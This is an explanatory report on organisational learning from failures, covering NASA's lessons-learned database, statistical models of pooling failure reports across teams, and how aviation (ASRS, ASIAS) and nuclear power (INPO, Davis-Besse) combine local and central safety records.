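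The six satisfied managers make up 21% of the 28, close to the 17.5% in GAO's survey who had applied a lesson. The questions were different and the group of 28 was small, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, neither survey suggests that more than a small minority of managers got much from the system.

The centres were partly to blame, because half of them lacked the committee that the 2005 procedure required to oversee the process. Six of the ten did not link lessons to their engineering standards, so an engineer who followed the standards would not come across the lessons. Headquarters had checked the centres' compliance only once, in 2010, and had not checked whether the committees were doing their job.

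Spending also had little visible connection with results. In 2009, NASA spent about $511,000 on the system and added 23 lessons, or roughly $22,000 a lesson, though the money also paid for running the system and some other work. NASA budgeted $782,000 for the system in fiscal year 2011. Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 over three years and contributed five lessons, while the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) received $70,000 and contributed 35. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Glenn, because part of its money supported knowledge sharing across the agency.

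JPL was the only centre that contributed steadily. From 2006 to 2009 it supplied 47 of the 84 lessons that reached the system. The auditors noted that the 11 JPL managers in their survey paid most attention to JPL's own lessons process, which applied to all of its projects. A strong local process may therefore help a central record, because the centre has found, checked and written up its lessons before headquarters asks for any. JPL also had more to report because it ran a large share of the missions, as its 11 managers in the survey indicate, but this doesn't fully explain its contribution, since Goddard also runs many science missions and contributed only two lessons in those four years.

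### Four reasons for not using it

Managers gave four kinds of reasons: the content was irrelevant or dated, the search was poor, they had no time or reward for contributing, and nobody checked whether anyone applied a lesson. Centralisation explains much of the irrelevance and makes searching and contributing harder, but it has little to do with the missing check.

The complaint about content combines two problems: some lessons were old, and some were irrelevant. Lessons got old because, in 2002, nobody reviewed entries after they were added, and they stayed in the system indefinitely. A team's own record can go out of date in the same way if nobody maintains it. Irrelevance is more a result of putting everything in one place. The system held lessons from procurement, medical work and facilities as well as spacecraft, so any given reader could use only a small part of it. A team's own record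 starts out far more relevant because it covers the team's own equipment.

Some managers said their projects were unique. One applied lessons from each satellite in a series to the next, but did not submit them because they "would not be useful for any other project". Applying the lessons directly was sensible, and probably did more good than a database entry would have. But a manager who knows only one series cannot easily judge what other projects could use. The lesson from Mars Observer, for example, applied to a different spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander.

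Searching a record gets harder as more teams contribute, because readers have to rule out more entries to find each useful one. One manager told GAO that it was hard to get through the irrelevant lessons to the few "jewels". Another suggested separate systems for safety, technical matters and contracting, which fits Fosshage's findings about mixed records. Local records can also have poor search, but a team with 20 lessons can read them all. A large organisation has more reason to pay for a good index, though NASA was slow to do so.

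Lack of time would affect any kind of record. One project manager told the auditors that capturing lessons was "essentially unfunded scope" on projects already short of money and time, and that teams broke up soon after launch. The engineers at the space research centre gave almost the same reason for writing so little down.

A central record weakens the incentives to share lessons in two ways. First, a lesson in an agency-wide database mostly helps strangers, whereas one in a team's own notes will probably help the people who wrote it. The database entry also takes more work, because its writer has to explain the background and wait for several clearances. Second, more people can see a failure recorded centrally. Managers told GAO that they were reluctant to share failures in case others thought them poor managers, and one wrote that "people are never rewarded for telling about how they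 screwed-up". At NASA, the audience eventually included the public. A local record exposes failures to fewer people, though the team's own boss can still see them.

NASA's safety office counted how often people opened and searched the database, but not how often projects applied a lesson. A team that keeps its own record can just as easily forget to check whether its lessons are applied. A central office with the right authority could make checking easier, since it could ask every project the same question. Projects can meet a requirement to search without learning anything (one manager told the auditors that "we were able to say that we had checked this box"), so the office would have to ask what each project had changed.

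Many managers never encountered these difficulties because they did not know that the system existed or that they had to contribute to it. This was partly because headquarters kept the record. People usually know about a record their own team keeps, but headquarters has to tell them about a central one.

The three investigations show that a database and a written rule were not enough to make most managers use past lessons. None of them tested whether better use of the system would have prevented a failure. They also can't show that separate records would have done better, because many of the lessons that managers did not share through the system never reached other centres at all. GAO noted that managers valued informal conversations, but that these did not spread lessons systematically across the agency.

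### What NASA changed

In 2012 the NASA Office of Inspector General recommended that NASA develop a strategy for managing knowledge and decide whether the lessons system was worth its cost. It also recommended revising the project-management rules and the lessons procedure to fit the strategy and require only what NASA could afford to support. The chief engineer agreed with all four recommendations. He promised to appoint a chief knowledge officer, as NASA's outside safety panel had recommended, and to have a strategy by March 2013.

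He also said that the system was worth the roughly $750,000 a year his office spent on it, and cited its monthly usage figures. The auditors remained sceptical and kept that recommendation open. They had good reason, because a visit counts as use even if the manager finds nothing. Ten years earlier, GAO had asked NASA to track how effective its efforts were, which usage figures do not measure.

NASA kept the system and built a wider programme around it. The agency now has an Office of the Chief Knowledge Officer, which NASA described in 2026 as leading efforts to get vital information to the whole workforce. APPEL, a training and knowledge service, offers courses and other ways to share what projects have learned. NASA still calls the lessons database its "principal mechanism" for collecting and sharing lessons, but staff may also record lessons in local repositories, case studies and videos,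 and share them through courses and webinars. This combination is closer to what the managers asked for in 2001 than a database alone.

The database has changed too. A steering committee with members from every centre manages it, and a curator handles its daily operation. NASA says new lessons get an index entry, and users who have registered their interests automatically receive notices of matching lessons. These notices address GAO's complaint that people had to search for everything themselves. Michael Bell, who has managed the lessons programme, has looked for ways to use AI with the database in *Ideas for Applying Artificial Intelligence to NASA Lessons Learned*. On NASA's podcast *Small Steps, Giant Leaps*, he encouraged staff to share their mistakes, because hidden ones could harm the agency repeatedly.

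Kennedy Space Center has also announced new lessons to its staff by email. NASA's *How to Get Your Knowledge Known* (2024) reproduces a message from August 2023 that lists a lesson about the accidental lifting of a tank alongside one about software licences. The message also has sections for health and wellness and for food services. Emails like this should make more people aware that the system exists, but readers still have to pick out the safety lessons. Sending a lesson also doesn't show that anyone applied it. To find that out, NASA would have to ask its project managers again, as GAO and the auditors did.

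## How much does pooling reports from several teams help?

Few NASA managers got much out of the agency's shared database, but that doesn't show how useful a complete and widely read record could be. Pooling could help because serious failures are rare in any one team, so a team that has had one can easily dismiss it as a fluke. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, a 2009 article on organisational learning, people who try to learn from a rare event notice many peculiarities and outside influences in it, which holds back learning across the organisation. A second failure of the same kind is harder to dismiss, and pooling makes it more likely that someone will see both.

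### Ten teams with the same rare failure

In an invented example, ten teams use similar equipment, and each has a particular failure once every five years on average, or 0.2 times a year. The failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one team doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The number of failures in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

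If m is the average number of failures that enter a record each year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. The chance of exactly one is m × e^(−m). Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance of two or more:

1 − e^(−m)(1 + m)

For a single team, m is 0.2 and the chance of two or more failures in a year is 1.8%. The chance that at least one of the ten teams has two or more is 16%. For a central record that includes every failure, m is 2 and the chance is 59%. The gap between 16% and 59% is due entirely to years in which several teams have one failure each, and none of them can tell from its own record that the failure was more than bad luck. On average, a single team has its second failure after ten years, while the central record has its second after one year.

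A rate of 0.2 is plausible. *Learning without Borders* (Shanks, Bil and Fernhout, 2015) describes a central record of medical errors at the Amsterdam branch of the aid charity Médecins Sans Frontières. Over three years, 38 projects in 18 countries reported 179 errors, of which 24 were wrong or late diagnoses. That is about 0.2 diagnosis errors per project per year. A project that looked only at its own reports would have had few such errors to learn from, though there were presumably more errors than were reported.

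### When some failures go unreported

Suppose that only 40% of the failures in the invented example reach the central record, because people withhold some and overlook others. The central record's m falls from 2 to 0.8, and its chance of containing two or more failures falls from 59% to 19%. That is only slightly above the 16% chance that at least one of ten complete local records contains a repeat. If fewer than about 36% of failures reached the central record, an organisation would be more likely to notice a repeat from the ten local records.

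Local records have gaps too. If each team logged only 80% of its own failures, the chance that at least one local record contains a repeat would drop to 11%, and the central record would match that chance if teams reported about 28% of their failures to it.

The break-even point also depends on who needs the information. The 36% figure measures whether anyone in the organisation sees a repeat. An engineer in one team may only want to know whether the failure has happened to anyone this year, and even a poor central record helps greatly with that.

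| What the engineer can read | Average failures a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own team's complete record | 0.2 | 18% | 1.8% |
| Central record, 40% of failures reported | 0.8 | 55% | 19% |
| Central record, all failures reported | 2.0 | 86% | 59% |

For this engineer, the central record is better than the team's own when more than 10% of failures reach it, because ten teams that each report a tenth of their failures supply as many reports as one team that reports all of its failures.

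An organisation can also keep both team and central records. If each team keeps a complete record and reports a random 40% of its failures to the central office, the chance that either a team or the central office sees a repeat is 28%. This is well below 59%, but higher than with either kind of record alone at that level of reporting.

All these figures assume that failures go missing at random. The foam strikes missing from NASA's shuttle database show that this assumption is optimistic. If teams consistently leave out one kind of failure, the central record will contain almost nothing about it, even if the overall reporting rate is high.

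### Estimating one team's failure rate

Pooling can also help an organisation judge how failure-prone a particular team is. Suppose one of the ten teams has two failures in two years. Its estimated rate from its own record is 1.0 a year, five times the average, but over such a short period the difference may be due to chance. Even if all ten teams had the same true rate of 0.2 a year, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of them had two or more failures in two years.

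Giving every team the overall average of 0.2 is the opposite extreme, because it ignores the possibility that this team really is worse. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each team's rate from its own data and everybody else's. A common version, the Gamma-Poisson model, estimates the rate as

(a + x)/(b + t)

where x is the number of failures the team has had and t is the number of years observed. The numbers a and b describe what the other teams' records suggest about teams in general. They work like extra experience added to the team's own, as if somebody had already watched it for b years and seen a failures.

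With a = 2 and b = 10, a team with no record of its own gets the average, 2/10 or 0.2 failures a year. The team with two failures in two years gets (2 + 2)/(10 + 2), or about 0.33, which is above the average but much closer to it than to the team's own rate of 1.0. A team with no failures in two years gets 2/12, or about 0.17, which is more sensible than an estimate of zero. As a team adds years to its own record, its estimate depends less on the other teams.

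The value of b controls how far each team's estimate is pulled towards the average, and it should be smaller when the teams differ more. If they are very different, a = 0.2 and b = 1 might suit. The average is still 0.2, but the estimate for the team with two failures is now 0.73. If the teams are almost identical, a = 20 and b = 100 might suit, and the same team's estimate is 0.22. An organisation can estimate a and b from the spread of its teams' records, but only if somebody can see all the records. With ten teams and a rare failure, the result will be rough.

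In the Gamma-Poisson model, a run of near misses raises the estimate of how often a team gets into danger, but it doesn't make an accident due. How often such danger ends in an accident can't be estimated from a count of near misses alone. People tend to misread a run of near misses in two opposite ways. *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association for workplace health professionals, describes both as forms of the gambler's fallacy. Some people, especially safety professionals, think an accident is overdue, while others think near misses will keep ending harmlessly.

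### When pooled figures mislead

A pooled average can hide a dangerous team. Suppose nine of the ten teams have a true rate of 0.1 failures a year and the tenth has a rate of 1.1. The average is still 0.2, which is twice the rate of the nine safer teams and less than a fifth of the rate of the tenth. Partial pooling with a = 2 and b = 10 would help only a little here. If the tenth team had two failures in two years, the estimate would again be 0.33, but this time the team's own figure of 1.0 would be much closer to the true rate. So if managers have a particular reason to think a team is different, such as new equipment or a riskier task, they should not take the average as evidence that the team is safe.

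Teams may also differ in how much work they do. If one team runs ten times as many tests as another, t should count tests instead of years, or the busier team will look careless.

Differences in reporting can be just as misleading. If two teams have the same failure rate but one reports 80% of its failures and the other 20%, the team that reports more will look four times as dangerous. Reporting rates can also change over time. Shanks and colleagues found that reports at Médecins Sans Frontières rose from 31 in the first year to 42 in the second and 106 in the third. This was probably because staff got used to a new system and came to trust it, not because medical errors more than tripled. A manager who read only the totals could have concluded that care was getting much worse.

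Pooling also requires teams to recognise when they have had the same failure. If all ten teams reported everything but each used its own name for the failure, a search for one name would return only one team's reports. The chance of finding a repeat under the same name would fall from 59% to 16%, the same as with ten separate records. Even two names, used equally often, would reduce it to 46%.

People can disagree about a case even when they use the same words for it. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, a review of patients' records, compared the judgements of the general practitioners (GPs) who read them. In 3,447 cases, the GPs agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred. This sounds excellent, but most patients had suffered no such harm, so two reviewers who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time without reading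 anything. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, and here it was only 0.12. That implies that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. (Kappa tends to be low when almost every answer is the same, so it may exaggerate the disagreement a little.)

The GPs and the study team agreed on 69.0% of 335 cases, with a kappa of 0.37. The GPs often saw harm where the study team saw poor care that had done no harm. Teams in one organisation could easily differ in the same way over what counts as a near miss. If they did, the differences between their counts would partly reflect their different standards.

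A shared reporting form can reduce such differences, but LSE's *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010) points out that information systems have definitions of "error" and "near miss" built into them. If the form's definition is too narrow, every team will leave out the same events. It therefore helps to keep the written account as well as the category. *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care* analysed reports from the national record for England and Wales, in which each reporter had rated how severe the harm was. Where the rating conflicted with the written description, the researchers reclassified the case under the World Health Organization's definitions, which they could not have done if the record had stored only the ratings.

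### The cost of searching a larger record

Another invented example shows how serious the search problem that NASA's managers complained about can be. Suppose that a central record holds 10,000 entries, of which 20 are relevant to an engineer's problem. The search tool returns 90% of the relevant entries and 5% of the irrelevant ones. The engineer gets 18 relevant entries and 499 irrelevant ones, so only about 3.5% of the results are relevant.

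The engineer's own team has a record of 500 entries, of which five are relevant. The same tool would find four or five of them and return about 25 irrelevant entries, so about 15% of the results would be relevant. This proportion is higher than before only because 1% of the entries in the local record are relevant, instead of 0.2%.

At two minutes an entry, the engineer could read the local results in an hour, but the central results would take 17 hours. The central search finds four times as many useful reports, and one of them might be the one that matters, but few people with a deadline will read for 17 hours to find out. To match the local record's proportion of useful results, the tool would have to return only about 1% of the irrelevant entries instead of 5%. Ranking the results would also help, because the engineer could stop after the first page if the tool put the best matches there.

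The health service in England and Wales shows how large this problem can get. Its national reporting system received 492,526 reports between April and June 2015, about 5,400 a day and 15.8% more than a year earlier, according to *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*. Reviewers reading reports by hand could no longer keep up. The paper investigates whether software can sort the reports by type and severity. But a sorting tool still makes mistakes like the one in the example, and with this many reports, even a small error rate misplaces thousands.

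### Learning from a single event

A more basic limit of counting is that nobody can count a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind with a reliably small relative error, unless it makes some assumption about how the rare kinds are distributed. Relative error is what matters for rare disasters, because chances of one in a thousand and one in a hundred differ by less than one percentage point, but the second means ten times as many disasters. A pooled record will usually be missing fewer kinds of failure than a team's own record, but without such an assumption, the organisation still can't reliably tell how much risk is left in the kinds it hasn't seen.

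One answer is to learn more from each event. *Experiencing the Improbable* says people can treat a rare event either as a probability to estimate from how often it has happened or as a unique occasion to work out what is going on. The calculations above use the first approach, and they undervalue records in which a single report can change how people understand a system. Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations Concept Note 1* (2022) favours pooling data from many operators, but also argues that even statistically insignificant events can sometimes reveal hazards and causes nobody had considered.

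*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is the classic account of how organisations learn from very few events. It describes how an organisation can experience an event more richly, or simulate experience it has not had, for example by working out how a near miss could have ended. Simulation is the reason for the "or fewer" in the title, because it lets an organisation learn from an accident that never happened. If the staff at Davis-Besse had asked what the stuck valve would have done at full power, they could have learned much of what the industry later learned from Three Mile Island.

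In *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly*, Beck and Plowman (2009) say that experiencing an event richly involves asking what it means while it is still unfolding. It also involves collecting interpretations from many people and comparing what each of them values about the outcome, since a production manager may see a success where a safety engineer sees a narrow escape. One event may then yield several conflicting lessons, which is useful at first because it gives the organisation more possible responses.

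Eventually, though, people have to agree on enough to act. March and colleagues describe a tension between reaching agreement about what happened and getting it right. A central record with one approved lesson for each failure makes agreement easier, but if that lesson is wrong, everyone will learn the same mistake. Local records preserve more explanations, but nobody may ever compare them. Beck and Plowman think middle managers are in the best position to manage this tension, because they deal with both the front line and top management. In their model, middle managers bring out conflicting views early on and reconcile them later. The model is theoretical. Beck and Plowman illustrate it with the loss of Columbia, where they think middle managers were not involved enough, but one disaster can't show that involving them would have worked.

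This is another reason to keep a team's original account, along with any dissenting explanations. Keeping both makes each entry longer and a large record even slower to read. An organisation could avoid this by circulating a short warning and leaving the full account with the team, as long as other teams know where to find it.

### Why partly isolated groups can find better solutions

A different line of theory suggests that too much sharing can harm learning even when sharing takes no time or effort. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, simulated an organisation whose members try to form correct beliefs about 100 yes-or-no facts. Each member starts with random beliefs or no opinion. The beliefs are grouped in blocks of five. A block earns five points if all five beliefs are correct and zero otherwise, so the highest possible score is 100.

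People learn by copying. Each person starts with links to six others in the same small group and looks at which of them are scoring better. On each of the 100 facts, the person has a 30% chance of adopting the majority view of those better performers. This repeats until nobody changes their mind. The researchers varied the proportion of links that randomly connected different groups, and ran each version 100 times.

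Long-run scores were highest when about 10% of the links crossed between groups. With more links between groups, the organisation learned faster but settled on a worse answer. The average score was only about 36.7 when everyone was linked to everyone else. With complete isolation it was close to zero, hardly an improvement on the average of about 0.4 expected from random beliefs. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, the revised version published in 2010, also found that moderate linking between groups gave the best results.

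In a fully connected organisation, everyone quickly copies the beliefs of whoever happens to be ahead, including the mistaken ones, which reduces the variety of ideas. Others may drop the missing piece of a better answer before anyone can combine it with the rest. Partly isolated groups have time to develop different partial answers, and a few links between them are enough for the best parts to spread.

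This is a good reason to be careful about making every team adopt a remedy as soon as one team finds it. The faulty bolting procedure at the oil company Monteiro and colleagues studied spread in much the same way.

The simulation is a much weaker reason to keep failure reports local. The people in it copy each other's beliefs, whereas an engineer who reads about a failure learns a fact and can still disagree about the remedy. The model also has no way for new ideas to enter once everyone agrees, while real organisations hire new people and encounter unexpected failures. Its main measure of success is the final score, but when failures can kill people, a better answer in ten years may not make up for the harm done by learning slowly. The 10% figure is not a target for how many reports to share, because it refers to links between people in a model that contains no reports.

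The theory is therefore most relevant to problems with several interlocking parts and no obvious solution. The fact that a relief valve can stick open while the water level rises is useful on its own, and every plant with that valve should hear about it at once. But the best long-term response might be a better indicator, different training, a redesigned valve or some combination of these, so it could help to let plants try different solutions and compare the results. They would still need to agree on a temporary safeguard, because a plant trying a poor solution is exposed to the same accident.

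## How do aviation and nuclear power combine local reports with central records?

American airlines and nuclear plants keep detailed records of their own safety problems and pass some of what they learn to central bodies. In aviation, the central bodies collect huge numbers of reports and protect the people who send them, but mostly can't make anyone act. The nuclear industry names the plant where an event happened and, for the most serious events, expects every other plant to respond.

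### The path of one aviation report

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA, accepts reports from anyone involved in American aviation. It was a response to the crash of TWA Flight 514. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS began operating on 15 April 1976 and has since received more than 2.3 million reports.

In 2023 the system handled a concern about confusing pavement markings near a runway at Los Angeles. Such a report starts with an online or paper form. The reporter describes what happened and writes their name and contact details on a strip at the top.

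According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the years up to 2023, two analysts then read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they combine accounts when several people have reported the same event. If a report describes a hazard that somebody should look at soon, ASRS sends an alert to an organisation that could fix it, leaving out anything that would identify the reporter.

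An analyst may also call the reporter to clarify details. ASRS then returns the strip with the reporter's name on it and keeps no copy. For reports that deserve fuller study, the analysts classify the event under standard headings, check the classification and add the report to a public database. Finally, ASRS destroys the original.

In the Los Angeles case, the airport replied that the area met the standards but that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the painted X that showed the pavement was closed and move it closer to the runway. Another alert that year concerned two charts that showed different directions for a holding pattern, and an FAA office said it should have them corrected by October. ASRS cannot order corrections, and these cases don't show how often its alerts lead to changes, because NASA presents them as successes.

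Most ASRS reports do not lead to an alert. By the end of 2023, ASRS had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ASRS keeps basic data on every report, but its public database includes the reporter's own account for only some of them, which analysts select by judgement.

Reports can also help without an alert. ASRS publishes extracts in a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, so pilots can learn from them without waiting for the FAA to act. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, cites one issue's account of a pilot who was speeding up for take-off when the shadow of another aircraft, landing immediately in front, appeared on the runway. Other reports have supported new rules. Some showed that even drinking coffee could dangerously distract pilots, and these contributed to the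 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit at critical times.

However, the FAA did not act promptly on one hazard that ASRS analysts found. The analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. The analysts depended on the FAA, a separate agency, to act on these findings, but Tamuz reports that the findings did not reach the right decision-makers there and that the FAA took no corrective action until there had been several accidents.

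### Why NASA receives the reports

The FAA started its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. But it can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. In August 1975 the FAA therefore agreed that NASA, which has no such powers, would collect and analyse the reports instead.

The FAA's official guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), describes two protections. The FAA may not use a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), or information derived from it, to take action against anyone involved, and NASA will not hand over anything that would identify them. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with names attached.

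The other protection covers violations that the FAA learns about another way, such as from a controller. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold. The violation must have been unintentional. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. And the pilot must prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The pilot can use the returned strip as proof, so NASA doesn't need to keep a list of names.

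This offer affects what pilots write. Tamuz found that some send only a few bare facts, such as how far they strayed from their assigned altitude, apparently just to protect themselves. Others describe dangers in detail even when they have broken no rule and have nothing to gain. Fear of punishment is therefore not the only influence on whether people report, though removing it helps. Reports can also increase because incentives change, so ASRS counts are a poor measure of how dangerous flying has become.

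The FAA also runs a separate system for reports of near midair collisions. If a pilot uses it to report a near collision in which they broke a rule, the FAA can use the report to act against them. The same pilot could report the event to ASRS and be eligible for protection. This is an example of the conflict Wei and Heim described between accountability, which the near-collision system serves, and learning, which ASRS serves.

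### What airlines collect themselves

Airlines run two kinds of safety programme. In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots and other staff report problems in their own words. In Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), the airline analyses measurements from its aircraft, such as speed, flight path and engine temperature. These measurements can show that an aircraft came in to land too fast even if the crew didn't notice or chose not to report it, but a crew's report is often needed to explain why it happened.

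An ASAP report normally goes to a committee of airline managers, union representatives and an FAA inspector. American Airlines pioneered this model with its pilots' union and a regional FAA office. Unlike ASRS, ASAP involves the regulator directly. This works because the FAA responds to an unintentional violation revealed in a report with an administrative reprimand instead of a harsher penalty.

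Keeping the report at the airline makes it easier to act on. The committee knows which procedure the crew was following and can send a pilot for retraining, rewrite the procedure or ask the FAA to clarify a rule. American has used reports in all three ways. ASRS removes the airline's name, so an analyst who reads 20 similar reports can't tell whether they all come from one airline with a badly written checklist. But an airline may treat an event as a one-off when it has already happened at five other airlines.

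Airlines can keep their own safety reports and also share them. British Airways built a reporting system for itself, and other airlines later adopted it. Because they used the same system, they could pool their data while each could still correct its own operations. AeroSafety World's *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (2008) describes a similar combination in the United States, where airlines stored their ASAP reports in their own secure databases and also sent them to ASRS.

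### How ASIAS moved from joint queries to a shared store

In August 2006, the crew of a regional jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed. The United States had not had a fatal accident of this kind for 20 years. FAA analysts then searched past records and found 116 earlier wrong-runway events and nine airport layouts that had helped cause them. Jay Pardee, the FAA official in charge of safety analysis, told AeroSafety World that each airline's own database would probably have shown no more than one such event.

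This was a strong argument for looking across airlines, but not for simply collecting more reports. Most of the 5.4 million records the analysts searched came from ASRS and two government accident databases, which were already central. Before the crash, nobody had asked about wrong runways, and there was no practical way to search that much text. New software let the analysts search the records in ten days.

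In October 2007, the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to do such work routinely. MITRE, a non-profit corporation that runs a research centre for the FAA, designed the system and analyses the data. Seven airlines were taking part by April 2008.

The original design was a federated record, in which airlines kept the source data on their own premises. An authorised analyst could query all of their servers together, along with government data, but the airlines' servers returned only encrypted summary statistics with the identities removed. MITRE stored the results. A written agreement between MITRE and each airline set out how to remove identities and what MITRE could use the data for.

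The first study examined warnings from a device that alerts the crew when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Flight data showed clusters of these warnings near several airports in mountainous country. Frequent unexplained warnings are dangerous because crews may begin to ignore them. Analysts compared the locations with terrain maps, radar tracks and the altitudes that controllers had assigned. They found that some approaches required sharp turns or steep descents, and that controllers' minimum altitudes did not always fit the way the warning software worked. An airline could have counted its own warnings but could not have changed the controllers' altitudes. In 2009, a joint industry and government safety team adopted the first measures based on this work.

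Summary statistics can show that warnings are common on a particular approach, but not that the crew on one flight was also dealing with a late instruction and a strong tailwind. To see that, an analyst has to link the crew's report to the same aircraft's flight data, radar track and weather. According to ASIAS's published history, its members agreed to link their data this way in 2015, and a working prototype followed in 2016. A 2021 study of faulty landing-guidance signals was possible only with the combined data.

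ASIAS used to be a common search over data stored on the airlines' own servers, but it has become much more centralised. ASIAS says its process now starts by taking in reports and data on individual flights, combining them and removing identities. MITRE safeguards the airlines' de-identified data. The published history does not say when copies first left the airlines' servers, so the change may have been gradual.

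The rules on who can read the data have changed less. Each airline still owns the data it submits, and no other member can read it directly. An airline can compare itself with an anonymous average, and so learn that its crews get more ground-proximity warnings than average, but it can't find out which competitor gets the fewest.

More airlines have joined ASIAS as it has grown. McCollum reports in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* that 46 airlines, with more than 99% of US airline operations, were contributing data by its fifteenth anniversary. With this coverage, ASIAS is unlikely to miss a common problem just because an affected airline hasn't joined. Problems can still take years to fix. At Denver, the FAA introduced a safer approach path in 2022 after a decade of work on the risk of collisions between arriving aircraft. Airlines also still need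 their own safety systems, which ASIAS complements rather than replaces, according to an official quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation.

### How one nuclear event reaches every plant

American nuclear plants also begin with their own records. Each has a corrective action programme in which staff log problems, from small defects to serious failures. According to Carroll, someone then investigates the problem and recommends changes, and the plant is supposed to check that it made the changes and that they worked.

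Plants report only some of these problems beyond the plant. They must report events that meet certain criteria to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which pools them because any one plant has so few. Tamuz points out that an event just below the threshold can go unreported, although the NRC's inspector at the plant may know about it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, encourages plants to share such events through a system closed to outsiders. The industry founded INPO after Three Mile Island to spread lessons between plants and, according to Carroll, to head off further regulation.

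In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, found a hole in the reactor's lid, or reactor head. Leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The lining held, although it wasn't designed for that. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant through the hole.

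Davis-Besse entered the damage in its corrective action programme and reported it to the NRC, which told operators of similar reactors to report on the condition of their own. INPO screens reports from plants to decide which are relevant to other plants. Many of its notices only inform plants about an event, but the most serious kind contains recommendations that each plant has to respond to. In November 2002 INPO issued a notice of this kind about Davis-Besse, asking plants to discuss the case with their managers and supervisors, assess their own attitudes to safety and identify any unexplained abnormal conditions.

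When INPO teams visit plants to evaluate them, they check how the plants have responded to such recommendations. INPO grades the plants, and the grades matter to company executives and to the industry's insurer. This gives INPO a kind of authority that ASRS lacks, even though INPO is not a regulator and can't close a plant.

Plants need personal contact with each other as well as notices. Carroll considers it an early sign of trouble when a plant withdraws from this contact, and cites Millstone in Connecticut. That plant pulled back from industry activities in the 1980s under financial pressure from building a third reactor.

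### The warnings Davis-Besse already had

The hole at Davis-Besse is a hard test for this arrangement because the plant had received the relevant lessons years earlier. The cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and evaporates, the acid left behind can become concentrated enough to corrode ordinary steel quickly. In 1988, after leaks had damaged equipment at several plants, the NRC wrote to operators requiring programmes to find such leaks and assess the damage, and Davis-Besse had one.

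A more specific warning came in 2001, when the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor head. Oconee's reactors came from the same manufacturer as Davis-Besse's. That August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors about their own inspections and plans. It wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, argued for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February.

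The plant's own records also held much of the evidence of corrosion. During a shutdown in 2000, workers found rust-coloured boric acid on the head, and they restarted the reactor without removing all of it. Filters in the radiation monitors kept clogging with fine rust, and boric acid built up on the air coolers. Staff treated these as separate maintenance problems and blamed leaks from joints higher up. Nobody put the evidence together to ask whether the head itself was corroding.

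An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage had been preventable. It found that the NRC, the plant and the industry had all failed to adequately review and follow up relevant operating experience. It criticised the plant for not giving safety problems enough attention, and the NRC for not bringing together what it knew about the plant. It also recommended that the NRC check what plants had done about a sample of its earlier notices.

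Requiring a reply was not enough either. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and acknowledged that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in Davis-Besse's replies to the 2001 request. A count of replies would have included the plant's. Only an inspection of the head, or of good photographs of it, could have shown that the answer was wrong.

Sharing experience between plants did partly work in this case, though. Workers found the hole because they were inspecting and repairing the tubes, largely in response to what Oconee had found. The warning came in time to prevent an accident but not the damage, and FirstEnergy's request for a delay reduced the remaining safety margin. One case also can't show how many other plants repaired leaks early because of the same notices, since damage that was prevented doesn't get investigated.

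### What gets selected, and who has to answer

All these systems filter what reaches the people at the centre, and each filter can remove something important. ASRS lets reporters decide what counts as a safety problem, so it can receive reports of hazards nobody has named yet. Formal criteria produce more consistent records but can exclude obvious dangers. Tamuz describes a near miss over LaGuardia Airport in New York that controllers did not report because it fell outside the technical definition of an operational error.

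| System | What reaches central review | Who removes identities | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Whatever people choose to report; analysts pick cases for alerts and full study | ASRS analysts, who also remove airline names | Nobody |
| ASIAS | Reports and flight data from members, plus government data | Originally done before data left the airline; now part of ASIAS's intake | No general duty; safety teams develop voluntary measures |
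| NRC event reports | Events that meet the legal criteria | The plant stays named | Plants, when the NRC requires an answer |
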